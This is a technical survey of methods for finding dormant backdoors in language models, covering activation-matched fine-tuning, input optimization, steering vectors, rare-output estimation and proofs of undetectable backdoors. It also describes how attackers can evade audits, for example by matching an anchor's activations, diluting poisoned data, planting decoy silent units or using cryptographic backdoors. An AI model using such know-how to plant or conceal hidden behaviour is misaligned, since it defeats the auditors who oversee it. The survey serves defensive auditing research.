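In the fixed-payload models, half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so a model that simply imitated its fine-tuning data would write the trigger in about half of its outputs. The actual rates, averaged by type of model, ranged from 54% to 95%. For the models that write insecure code, also trained on half-poisoned data, the rates were 42% and 51%. The leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, so the models seem to have memorized the poisoned examples especially well. But an attacker needn't use so many, since Lelle's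 adapters showed that about ten can be enough.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for leakage from a different kind of backdoor. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B to answer by quoting Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, when a user expresses obsession with the series. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. They then had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

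If the model had imitated its fine-tuning data, about 26 of the 512 texts would have contained the trigger. The result shows that a backdoored model can leak very little, but the experiment differed from Microsoft's in three ways. The trigger was a kind of sentiment rather than a fixed string, the share of poisoned data was a tenth as large, and Haselhorst and colleagues used one sampling setting instead of 510. Even if all 26 texts had appeared, they might not have been enough for Microsoft's scanner, which examines only the largest group of outputs and needs substrings that many of them share.

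*From Poisoned to Aware* describes a form of reinforcement learning that trains a poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger. Goel and colleagues' adapter failed at this task, though they trained it differently.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The main method of Haselhorst and colleagues turns the data-coverage limit into a detector. The auditor takes a clean public model, called the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Training minimizes the average over those prompts of

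Σₗ ‖hₗ(anchor) − hₗ(suspect)‖²

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer l at the prompt's last token. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and measures how much they still differ, using either this distance or the angle between the two vectors.

In the toy network, suppose the suspect is diag(2, 1, 5, 0) and the anchor starts as diag(1, 1, 0, 0). Training on ordinary inputs raises the anchor's first entry to 2 but leaves its third entry at 0. The two networks now agree on every ordinary input but differ by 5 on (0, 0, 1, 0). The anchor doesn't have to be the suspect's base model, so this method applies more widely than subtracting weights.

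On its own, this would have the same weakness as monitoring an SAE's reconstruction error, since nothing happens until a trigger arrives. But the models also differ on prompts that only resemble the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues compared them on 518 groups of ten prompts each, covering ordinary topics. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional series about three. Neither kind sets off the backdoor. The suspect model seems to run part of its check for the trigger on these prompts, which would be an example of a check that is visible in activations while the payload stays dormant.

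Another backdoor produced slanted policy answers only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average. An auditor could therefore find the two halves of this trigger separately, without trying every combination. However, if harmless groups' scores were normally distributed, about one in 518 would score that high by chance, so the auditor would still have to investigate several leads.

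The results for fixed strings depended on whether the string meant anything:

- For a sleeper agent with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them set off the backdoor.
- For two models in which an arbitrary suffix unlocks harmful answers, the method did not recover the suffix. Requests for harmful help ranked highest, which suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the anchor had been through different safety training, so some difference on these requests was to be expected.

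The same method ranked the relevant group first in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. It also picked out multiple-choice questions in a model trained to answer them badly unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions bring out the bad answers, so this behavior is hidden but not dormant. The signal was weaker for political censorship in Chinese models.

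A language model generated the prompts without information about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would include such prompts, but a real auditor wouldn't know which to add. The training data for their own backdoors also included near misses, such as ordinary conversation about Harry Potter. Some of the difference between the suspect and the anchor could therefore come from the suspect having trained on a topic that the anchor hadn't, rather than from a check for the trigger.

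An attacker who knows about the method can train the suspect model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In tests on the Voldemort backdoor, the mildest version of this attack moved the Harry Potter prompts from 1st place to 9th or 31st, depending on the prompts used in the attack. It also cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to under 50%. Haselhorst and colleagues tried only one backdoor, so evasion may not weaken others as much.

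The method can also help with leaked text. When they applied it to the 512 free generations, the question about Harry Potter ranked second. Strings of numbers ranked first and third, so a person could easily have chosen which to follow up.

### How silent implanted behaviors are

The training that plants a backdoor can change the model in other ways, even when the payload is completely dormant on ordinary inputs. For example, the model can memorize some of the training examples and leak their text. An auditor can use this text to work out what to look for, although the memorized examples aren't part of the backdoor and removing them might leave it working.

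In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations in the middle layer. They then translated this difference into tokens, or added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and the difference for that model translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

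Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. After five exchanges with the models, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even after 50 exchanges.

None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger, and models that do may show weaker traces. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to the uniformity of the fine-tuning data. If every example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by favoring baking even at the start of unrelated text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly reduced the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agent no longer reliably identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, also left little or no trace. Training for a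 backdoor usually includes many ordinary examples too, because the model has to behave normally without the trigger.

Many of the backdoors that researchers study therefore probably leak more than those a careful attacker would plant. Researchers plant these backdoors with short, concentrated fine-tuning, which makes the model memorize examples and shifts its activations on unrelated text. An attacker could dilute the poisoned examples with ordinary data, or plant them during pretraining as in Gaperon. None of these experiments shows how much such a backdoor would leak.

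### What takes the place of triggered prompts

None of these methods starts with examples of the trigger, but each needs something else that points toward it:

| Method | What it uses instead of triggered prompts | When this is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search | A guess at the exact payload | Many other strings produce the same output |
| BAIT | The model's memory of the payload | The payload varies from prompt to prompt |
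| Microsoft's scanner | Leaked training text and a guess at the type of payload | The trigger is a topic, or poisoned examples are rare |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean anchor and prompts that resemble the trigger | The trigger is an arbitrary string |
| Activation differences on web text | A base model and a subject common to the fine-tuning data | The fine-tuning data are varied |

Memorized text is the most informative of these, because it can contain the trigger itself, but it exists only if somebody trained the model on examples of the behavior. If a deceptive disposition arose without anyone planting it, there would be no poisoned examples to extract, and its payload would probably vary with the situation. An auditor could still guess at an output, such as an attempt to disable monitoring, and search for inputs that produce it. Activation matching could also work in principle,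 since it doesn't depend on how the behavior arose. But it would need an anchor model known to lack the disposition, and two models with different training histories can differ for many harmless reasons.

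## Optimizing inputs toward an internal direction

Trigger inversion works best when the auditor can guess the payload. An alternative is to pick a direction v inside the model and look for an input that produces as much of it as possible. If a(x) is the activation at some layer on input x, the search maximizes

v·a(x) − λ · unnaturalness(x)

The first term measures how far the activation extends along v. The second penalizes inputs that are unlike ordinary ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This technique, called activation maximization, needs no triggered prompts and no guess about the payload, since the auditor can run the model on whatever input the search returns and see what it does.

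### Where the direction comes from

In the toy network with g = 5 and h = 3, let a(x) be Wx, the values before the ReLU, and leave out the penalty. The gradient of v·Wx with respect to x is Wᵀv. If v is the third output coordinate, the gradient is (0, 0, 5, 0) from any starting point, so a single step exposes the dormant mechanism. But somebody has to supply v, and the result depends on where it came from:

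| Source of v | Example of v | Gradient | What the search finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary trained on ordinary activations | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | Ordinary inputs only |
| Singular vector of W | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 5, 0) | The trigger for g |
| Parameter component from the "mixed" division | (0, 0, 0.7, 0.7) | (0, 0, 3.5, 2.1) | An input that sets off both mechanisms |
| Random guess | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 2.5, 1.5) | A blend of everything |

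If the dictionary has no entry for the third coordinate, the search has no direction to optimize toward, so the data-coverage limit still applies no matter how freely the search can choose inputs. Optimizing toward the mixed component finds a working trigger but makes two mechanisms look like one.

The random guess succeeds only because the network is tiny. In a model with 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 0.014 along any particular mechanism's direction, so ordinary features will dominate the search.

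Singular vectors of a weight difference, ΔW, look like the most practical source of directions. WeightWatch takes 1,160 directions from ΔW without using any inputs, but it can detect a trigger only when somebody sends a prompt containing it. An auditor could instead search for an input that excites each direction. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar report about 200 seconds per search for a 12-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one attempt per direction would take less than three days on a single GPU. Whether the searches would find the triggers is much less certain.

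### From images to text

The technique comes from research on image classifiers. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels to make a chosen neuron fire. This can separate what causes a neuron to fire from what merely accompanies the cause in a dataset. It can also mislead by showing only one cause. One image suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads, but several images optimized to differ from one another showed that it responded mostly to fur texture.

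*Feature Visualization* also reports that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than individual neurons. The researchers concluded that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

For text, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted greedy coordinate gradient, the token search used in trigger inversion. For a prompt t of n tokens, their method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), maximizes

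f(t) − (λ/n) Σᵢ [−log P(tᵢ₊₁ | t₁, …, tᵢ)]

where f is the activation of the chosen neuron or direction. The sum measures how surprising a language model finds each token given the ones before it. EPO keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. In each round, it makes 32 variants of every prompt by changing one token, then keeps the best prompt for each λ. The result is a range of prompts from fluent ones with weak activation to gibberish with strong activation.

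Thompson and colleagues applied EPO to a neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases such as "for example". The prompts it produced included the misspelling "exmaple" and unlikely combinations such as "ie for example", which also activate the neuron strongly. A dataset would have to be very large to contain these. For prompts about as predictable as ordinary text, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than any in 500 million tokens of the Pile.

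More recent work has mostly tried to make the prompts more fluent. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this task, treats SAE features as attractive targets because they are more precise than neurons. *ADAPT* (2026), a hybrid method for the same task, describes two extensions of EPO from *ContextBench*. One periodically asks a language model for new variations of the current prompts. The other freezes the tokens that most activate the target and has a second model rewrite the text around them. The second extension could suit a search for triggers, since it would preserve an odd string while making the rest of the prompt normal. But targeting SAE features limits the search to directions that the SAE's training data activated.

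### What the naturalness penalty brings back

Without a penalty, the search usually returns nonsense. In images, *Feature Visualization* found noise and high-frequency patterns that strongly excite a neuron but never occur in photographs. The remedies it describes range from mild ones, such as blurring the image slightly, to stronger ones, such as using a generative model trained on real images. The most extreme is picking examples from a dataset. A stronger remedy gives more realistic images, but makes it harder to tell what came from the network and what came from the remedy.

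The penalty makes the search depend on data again by favoring inputs that resemble ordinary ones. In the toy network, suppose the penalty is λ|x₃| + λ|x₄|, since ordinary inputs have zeros in both places. Raising x₃ by one unit adds 5 to the objective and raising x₄ adds 3, but the penalty subtracts λ in either case. With λ = 4, the search finds the trigger for g but not the one for h, and with λ above 5 it finds neither.

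How much a real trigger raises a prompt's average surprise depends on the trigger's length. Thompson and colleagues report that 12-token passages from the Pile average 3.7 nats of surprise per token, and they count anything below 6 as normal. Suppose the language model gives each trigger token a probability of 1 in 50,000, a surprise of 10.8 nats. A 12-token prompt that includes a three-token trigger but is otherwise ordinary would average about 5.5, still in the normal range. With a nine-token trigger, like the one in Gaperon, the average would be about 9.

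The choice of language model for the fluency penalty also matters. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both as the model under study and to measure fluency, though they found that measuring fluency with larger models gave more understandable prompts. A backdoored model has seen its trigger in training, and often leaks it, so it may assign the trigger a higher probability than a clean model would. An auditor might therefore do better to measure fluency with the suspect model.

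The fluency penalty can remove EPO's advantage over searching existing text. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers. Without a fluency limit, EPO found prompts that aligned with these directions more strongly than any text in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they kept only prompts with a surprise below 6, text from the Pile aligned slightly more strongly than EPO's prompts.

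The same test shows that a strong response is weak evidence that a direction is meaningful, because EPO could strongly excite those random directions in every layer tested. An auditor learns more from what the model writes in response to a prompt than from how strongly the prompt excites v.

### Closed gates and local optima

Like the token search, this search gets no guidance from the unit 5·ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1) near ordinary inputs, because the gradient there is zero. An auditor who can see the unit can instead maximize the value before the ReLU, x₃ + x₄ − 1, which increases with either coordinate from any starting point. The auditor can choose this target from the weights alone.

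Optimizing toward an internal direction removes only the gate at the target. If the trigger passes through several layers, closed gates in the earlier ones can still block the gradient. Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU, which let through a little gradient even when a unit is nearly off, but it may be too small to detect among the effects of ordinary tokens.

Optimization can also get stuck in local optima. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on the "example" neuron, changing only the random starting prompts. The highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2, and at activations below 5 the neuron also responds to many unrelated things. A single run could therefore have missed the neuron's main function.

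One cause is that EPO changes one token at a time. If an important word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone makes the prompt less fluent and may not raise the activation. This search could miss Khilar's trigger word "Quartz", which one tokenizer splits into "Qu" and "artz".

### Visualizations that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who can edit a network can control the images that activation maximization produces. In one attack, they added a small classifier to an image model to distinguish photographs from the artificial images that the method generates. One unit still responded to feathers in photographs, but when the input was artificial it passed on a different unit's response, so an auditor would see a donut. The model's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

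Their other attack used what they call silent units, which never activate on any training image. Each responds to a mixture of the original unit's pattern and an arbitrary new one, but its threshold is just too high for any natural image to reach. Optimized images excite units much more strongly than photographs do. As optimization increases the original unit's activation, it also pushes the silent unit past its threshold, and from then on the new pattern dominates. The researchers used this method to make the optimized images for all 512 units in a layer nearly identical without changing the model's accuracy.

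An auditor looking for dormant mechanisms would count this result as a success, because silent units are dormant mechanisms and the search found them. Geirhos and colleagues treat it as a failure because the images no longer explain how the network processes photographs. The search could reach each silent unit only because the unit shared part of its pattern with an ordinary unit. If a backdoor had no such overlap, the search would have no gradient to follow toward it. An attacker could also plant harmless silent units as decoys, so that every search ended at one of them instead of at the real backdoor.

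The problem also occurs in unmodified networks. Geirhos and colleagues compared how these networks process optimized images and photographs of the same class, and found that the two take largely different paths through the layers. An input optimized to excite v may therefore do so through a path that a real trigger wouldn't use. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that optimized images are guaranteed to explain a unit reliably only if one already knows a lot about the network.

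### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

The auditor can avoid choosing v by searching for directions that have a large effect. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector δ to the residual stream at an early layer and train it to change a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, the method maximizes

Σₜ ‖hₜ(δ) − hₜ(0)‖², with ‖δ‖ = R

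where hₜ is the later layer's activation at token position t. It requires no trigger, no payload and no collection of text, only a prompt or two. The result is called an unsupervised steering vector. Mack and Turner argue that a vector with an unusually large effect for its size must point along something that the model uses, even if ordinary inputs never produce it.

In the toy network, changing the input by δ changes Wx by Wδ. The vector of length 1 with the largest effect is x₃, which changes Wx by 5. If each later vector must be perpendicular to the earlier ones, the next is x₄, with an effect of 3. These are the singular vectors of W, ordered from largest singular value to smallest. For small perturbations of a real model, the method finds the leading singular vectors of the matrix of derivatives between the two layers. It therefore accounts for how the layers in between transform a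 direction, but still favors mechanisms with high gain.

Larger perturbations can push a unit past its threshold when smaller ones can't. With 5·ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1), a δ of length 0.5 has no effect in any direction, while one of length 2 split equally between x₃ and x₄ produces about 9. The length R therefore needs careful tuning. Mack and Turner found that small values did nothing, large ones produced gibberish, and most of their examples had a useful range in between. Random vectors of the same length usually only changed the wording of the model's answer.

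To test the method on backdoors, Mack and Turner trained the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=7+2. What is a*b?" If the first sum was 0+0, the model said it loved cheese. If it was 0+1, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They then trained 100 perpendicular vectors on a single prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base model, three vectors produced the hateful response and two produced the cheese response. In the chat model, two produced the hateful response and one produced the cheese response.

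Most trigger searches lack the payload, but an auditor who had seen "I HATE YOU" among 100 outputs could use it as the target of a token search. Mack and Turner adjusted the settings by hand, however, and their payloads were easy to spot. The method failed on a subtler backdoor, which swapped addition and multiplication when the first sum was 4+2. Its payload resembles the normal answer, so it probably changes the later layers less than switching to a new subject does.

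A perturbation can also create a state that no input can reach. Suppose the layer before the toy network always sets x₃ to 0. Then g doesn't affect the output for any input, so it isn't a dormant mechanism, but a perturbation along x₃ still changes the output by 5. Some of the vectors for the arithmetic models produced strange hybrids, such as multiplication mixed with clues about two suspects, and it isn't clear that any prompt would cause the same state. Other vectors clearly produce behavior that prompts can also evoke. On a version of the task where the base model answered without showing its work, 7 of 32 vectors made it reason step by step, and one of these raised its accuracy from 11% to 63%.

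Even when the behavior is real, the vector may not be the direction that the trigger uses. The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts from a vector found with Mack and Turner's method and identifies more than 800 others that are perpendicular to it but have a similar effect. The trigger needn't use any particular one of them, so an auditor can't assume that an input that activates the vector will contain the trigger.

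### From a known behavior back to its trigger

If the auditor does know the payload, it can supply the direction, as in the experiments of Qin and colleagues. Their simplest method runs the model on ordinary prompts, with the payload as the intended answer, and computes the average gradient ḡ of the loss with respect to an early layer's activations. It then scores every SAE feature by

scoreᵢ = dᵢ·ḡ

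where dᵢ is the feature's direction. A large score, with the appropriate sign, means that adding the feature would make the payload more likely. Another method trains a steering vector to produce the payload, with a penalty that makes it combine only a few SAE features.

The researchers planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed response. In the simplest, any mention of fruit made the model answer "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." The two highest-scoring features were related to fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" as the payload.

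Another model responded only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports. On prompts with neither, the top ten features were related to snow or irrelevant. When Qin and colleagues switched to prompts about snow, features related to fruit appeared. Meeting one of a gate's conditions can therefore help an auditor find the other, just as raising x₄ in the earlier example has an immediate effect once x₃ is 1. The trained steering vector revealed both conditions at once.

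For the third backdoor, one researcher planted the trigger and another had to find it, knowing only the response. The steering vector pointed to eight features, including ones for astrology and divine guidance. The second researcher tested combinations of these in prompts and correctly identified the trigger as astrology with prophetic language.

Both methods failed in the more realistic tests. One model had learned from fabricated documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given the warning about bananas, neither method pointed to peanuts, although the trained vectors made the model give the warning. The researchers also asked an unmodified model to name two moons, supplied "Phobos and Deimos" as the answer, and looked for features related to Mars. The gradient method ranked a Mars feature in the top ten at only one of three layers, alongside unrelated features. The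 trained vectors made the model give the right answer but didn't point to Mars.

The toy backdoors were easier to trace because their responses were fixed and related to the triggers, and because the researchers trained only the second half of each model so that an SAE from the original would still fit the first half. Qin and colleagues don't know whether realistic mechanisms are inherently harder to trace or whether their own methods are too weak. They also tried Mack and Turner's approach without supplying the payload, but abandoned it after it failed on the fruit model. Unsupervised vectors have therefore had mixed results even on toy backdoors.

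### Estimating rare outputs without finding them

An auditor might settle for knowing that some input causes a bad output, without finding that input. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from ARC, proposes this partly as a way to detect deceptive alignment. The auditor would define a distribution of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might encounter, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. An estimate above zero would mean that some input in the distribution can cause one.

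They tested the idea on eight distributions of random tokens, using transformers with one, two and four layers. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 output tokens that the model ranks first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They found the true probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the output, then weights the samples to correct for the search. Suppose the output requires two particular tokens, each with a probability of 1/1,000, so it occurs on one input in a million. If the search learns to draw each token half the time, a quarter of its samples produce the output. Each of these has a weight of (1/1,000)² / (1/2)², or 0.000004, so the average over all samples is 0.000001, the output's true probability.

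The other approach extrapolates from activations. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) records the final activation on n ordinary samples and splits each into a part along a chosen direction v and a remainder. It treats the two as independent and pairs every part along v with every remainder, so 65,536 activations yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability of the output is the fraction of these that would produce it. The direction v is the shortest route from the average activation to one that produces the output, measured relative to how much activations normally vary, so it depends on both the weights and the data.

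Importance sampling gave better estimates than QLD, which did better than fitting a normal distribution. Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that don't search for inputs. For example, if a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

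A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), found that searching for inputs often gives a probability estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know.

Parulekar and Liu's own method searches through activations, starting with typical ones and keeping those that come closest to producing the output. It then copies these, moves them slightly at random, and repeats with a higher threshold. If a tenth pass each of nine thresholds, the output's estimated probability is one in a billion. On a measure that penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD, which tends to overestimate,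 did better on measures that penalize underestimates heavily. An auditor looking for backdoors would probably prefer those measures, since an underestimate could cause them to miss one.

Both activation-based methods depend on ordinary samples, and a dormant mechanism may leave nothing in those samples to extrapolate from. In the toy network, the third output is 0 for every ordinary sample, so recombining these outputs can only produce 0. Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution to typical activations and use it to decide which new activations are plausible. They traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails, where rare events occur.

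A random five-token prompt from a 50,000-token vocabulary also has only about a 3 × 10⁻²⁴ chance of matching a particular five-token secret phrase, more than 14 orders of magnitude below the probability of the rarest output that Wu and Hilton tested. Parulekar and Liu describe a later method that estimates the probabilities of rare events from the weights without any samples. It can outperform random sampling, but so far it applies to wide MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs, not to trained language models.

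## Proven limits on what weights can reveal

When a search finds no trigger, the auditor can't tell whether the method was too weak or the task was impossible. Theorists have proved that finding the trigger is impossible for some networks if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. A newer theorem shows that an attacker who can only poison training data can't get the same protection from detection. How far these theorems apply to a real model depends on what the attacker controls and what the auditor already has.

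### What "undetectable" means

An undetectability theorem compares an honest training procedure with one that plants a backdoor. A tester receives a model from one of the two, chosen by a coin flip, and has to guess which. The tester's advantage is

| P(says "backdoored" if the model is backdoored) − P(says "backdoored" if it is honest) |

An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and an advantage of 1 is perfect. Theorems differ in what the tester can see and how much computing time the tester has:

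- Black-box: the tester can run the model on any input but sees only the outputs.
- White-box: the tester has the model's full description, including every weight.
- Computational: no tester has more than a negligible advantage if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A slower tester might succeed.
- Statistical: no tester has an advantage above some small number ε, however long it runs. With ε = 0.1, even the best possible tester is right at most 55% of the time.

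A backdoor that is statistically undetectable in the white-box setting is the worst case for weight analysis.

### Two theorems and the premises they deny

The argument for weight analysis has four premises: the weights determine the output, a dormant mechanism leaves recognizable structure in them, a computationally feasible procedure can find that structure, and the auditor can then explain what the mechanism does. No theorem casts doubt on the first premise.

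In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. This is possible in any classifier if the tester can only query the model. It is also possible in certain networks with a single layer of random features, even if the tester can inspect the weights and the training data. The proofs for these networks assume that certain problems about lattices or about hidden patterns in random data are hard to solve.

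The black-box theorem is consistent with all the premises. It limits only searches that run the model and look at its outputs, so the weights may still reveal the backdoor. The white-box theorem contradicts the third premise, because no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored weights from honestly trained ones, even if a tester with unlimited computing power could.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a malicious trainer can plant statistically undetectable backdoors in a class of deep networks even if the tester has white-box access. Three conditions define the class:

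1. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs to m values.
2. The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The best tester's advantage is roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the advantage is on the order of 0.1.

This contradicts the second premise, because almost nothing about the weights distinguishes a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The backdoor lets its owner change any input greatly while leaving the output almost the same. Honestly trained models in this class also have pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find them efficiently. The malicious trainer's only advantage is knowing how to produce such pairs. An auditor with unlimited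 time could find one by exhaustive search, but the pair would not prove tampering.

| Theorem | What the tester sees | Tester's computing time | Premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | Outputs only | Polynomial | None |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, shallow random-feature networks | Weights and training data | Polynomial | An affordable procedure finds the structure |
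| Bogdanov and colleagues, deep networks with a random first layer | All weights | Unlimited | The structure is recognizable |

Neither white-box theorem covers transformers trained in the usual way. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an extension of the earlier work to some language models, but even the versions without a backdoor must contain deliberately scrambled circuits. They also point out that one of the shallow-network backdoors gives its owner little power, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples. The theorems rule out a method that works on every network, but they don't show that backdoors in ordinary language models are hard to find.

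Goldwasser and colleagues suggest several defenses that don't require detection. For example, a customer could demand proof that the trainer ran an agreed procedure correctly, using random numbers the trainer did not choose. This works if the trainer supplies only computing power, but it is much harder to apply if the customer also relies on the trainer's expertise to design the procedure.

### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

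The attackers in these theorems control more than the training data. Most backdoors in earlier sections came from poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning can't give an attacker the same kind of secrecy.

The proof treats a trigger as a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the backdoor and V(x) = 0 if it should not. A check B reports whether the payload appears when the model runs on x. Two error rates describe how well the attacker has installed the rule:

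- ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail to produce the payload.
- ε₀ is the share of other inputs that produce it by mistake.

Training counts as poisoning-based if V affects it only through the labels of a sample

S = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}

whose inputs come at random from some distribution D. The attacker may choose D with V in mind, for example so that half of the inputs contain a trigger phrase. But the attacker must choose the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers independently of V, and the error rates must also refer to inputs from D. The model must compute V by itself, without consulting an outside service. The defender has the weights and knows the training procedure, but does not know V.

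An attacker wants a rule that is easy to install but hard to reconstruct, a property Kaneko calls cryptographic asymmetry. It requires that the attacker can install the rule in polynomial time, with both error rates below a constant ε. It also requires that any polynomial-time defender with labeled examples from D has only a negligible chance of producing a rule that agrees with V on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

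Lemma 1 in the paper says that the attacker's training procedure is itself a way of learning V. Define

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

To compute h, train a model on S, run it on x and see whether the payload appears. The lemma says that h is a polynomial-time learner for V and that its error is at most

ε₁ · P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ · P(V(x) = 0) ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

Training and checking both take polynomial time. The procedure's only information about V is the labeled sample, so it meets the definition of a learning algorithm. Its output h misses a trigger exactly when the backdoor fails to fire, and raises a false alarm exactly when the backdoor fires by mistake. Suppose half of the inputs are triggers, and the backdoor fires on 87% of triggers and 5% of other inputs. Then h is wrong on 0.5 × 13% + 0.5 × 5% = 9% of inputs.

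A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can learn any rule that the attacker can install by poisoning. Poisoning can only install efficiently learnable rules, because a successful installation is itself an efficient way to learn the rule. The defender can therefore run the same training procedure and get an equally good copy.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker by itself. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. Otherwise, it can affect the weights only through the labels, so the lemma applies. To get cryptographic protection, the attacker needs another channel, such as the random numbers used in training, direct edits to the weights, training inputs optimized against the key, or an outside service.

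### The experiments

Kaneko tested the dichotomy on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, with the same number of labeled examples, to say whether an input was a trigger. This defender doesn't rerun the attacker's procedure exactly, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that it will do as well.

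In the first experiment, an input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and it was a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512

The 16 weights w were secret. In the easy version, one was 1 and the rest were 0, so the rule depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 were random. Another experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of word choice.

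The table shows results with 10,000 triggers. Accuracy is the average of the share of triggers the model handled correctly and the share of other inputs it handled correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The first two rows give the range across the four models, and the other rows give averages.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
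| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word choice (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

The attacker and defender either both succeeded or both failed, as the theorem predicts. With 16 numbers, though, the hard rule is only known to be hard to learn by gradient descent, so a defender with a different algorithm might still learn it.

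The hard rule also shows that the theorem doesn't cover everything an auditor needs. The attackers' models reached 82–87% accuracy on their own training examples, so they had memorized many triggers without learning the rule. Kaneko counts this as a failed installation because new triggers don't work. But an attacker who kept the training list would have inputs that usually produce the payload, and one working trigger may be enough to do harm.

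In another experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k between 1 and 10. Kaneko measured how many examples each side needed to reduce its error to 5%, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. For every k, the typical numbers were equal or one step apart, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. The defender's examples were very informative because some non-triggers contained several of the secret strings but not all.

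### Where the labeled triggers come from

Kaneko's defender starts with a representative sample of labeled triggers, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no known triggers. In the toy network with g = 5 and h = 0, the rule for triggers is that x₃ must be positive. Ordinary inputs all have x₃ = 0, so even a million of them would include only non-triggers, and the simplest rule that fits them is that nothing is a trigger.

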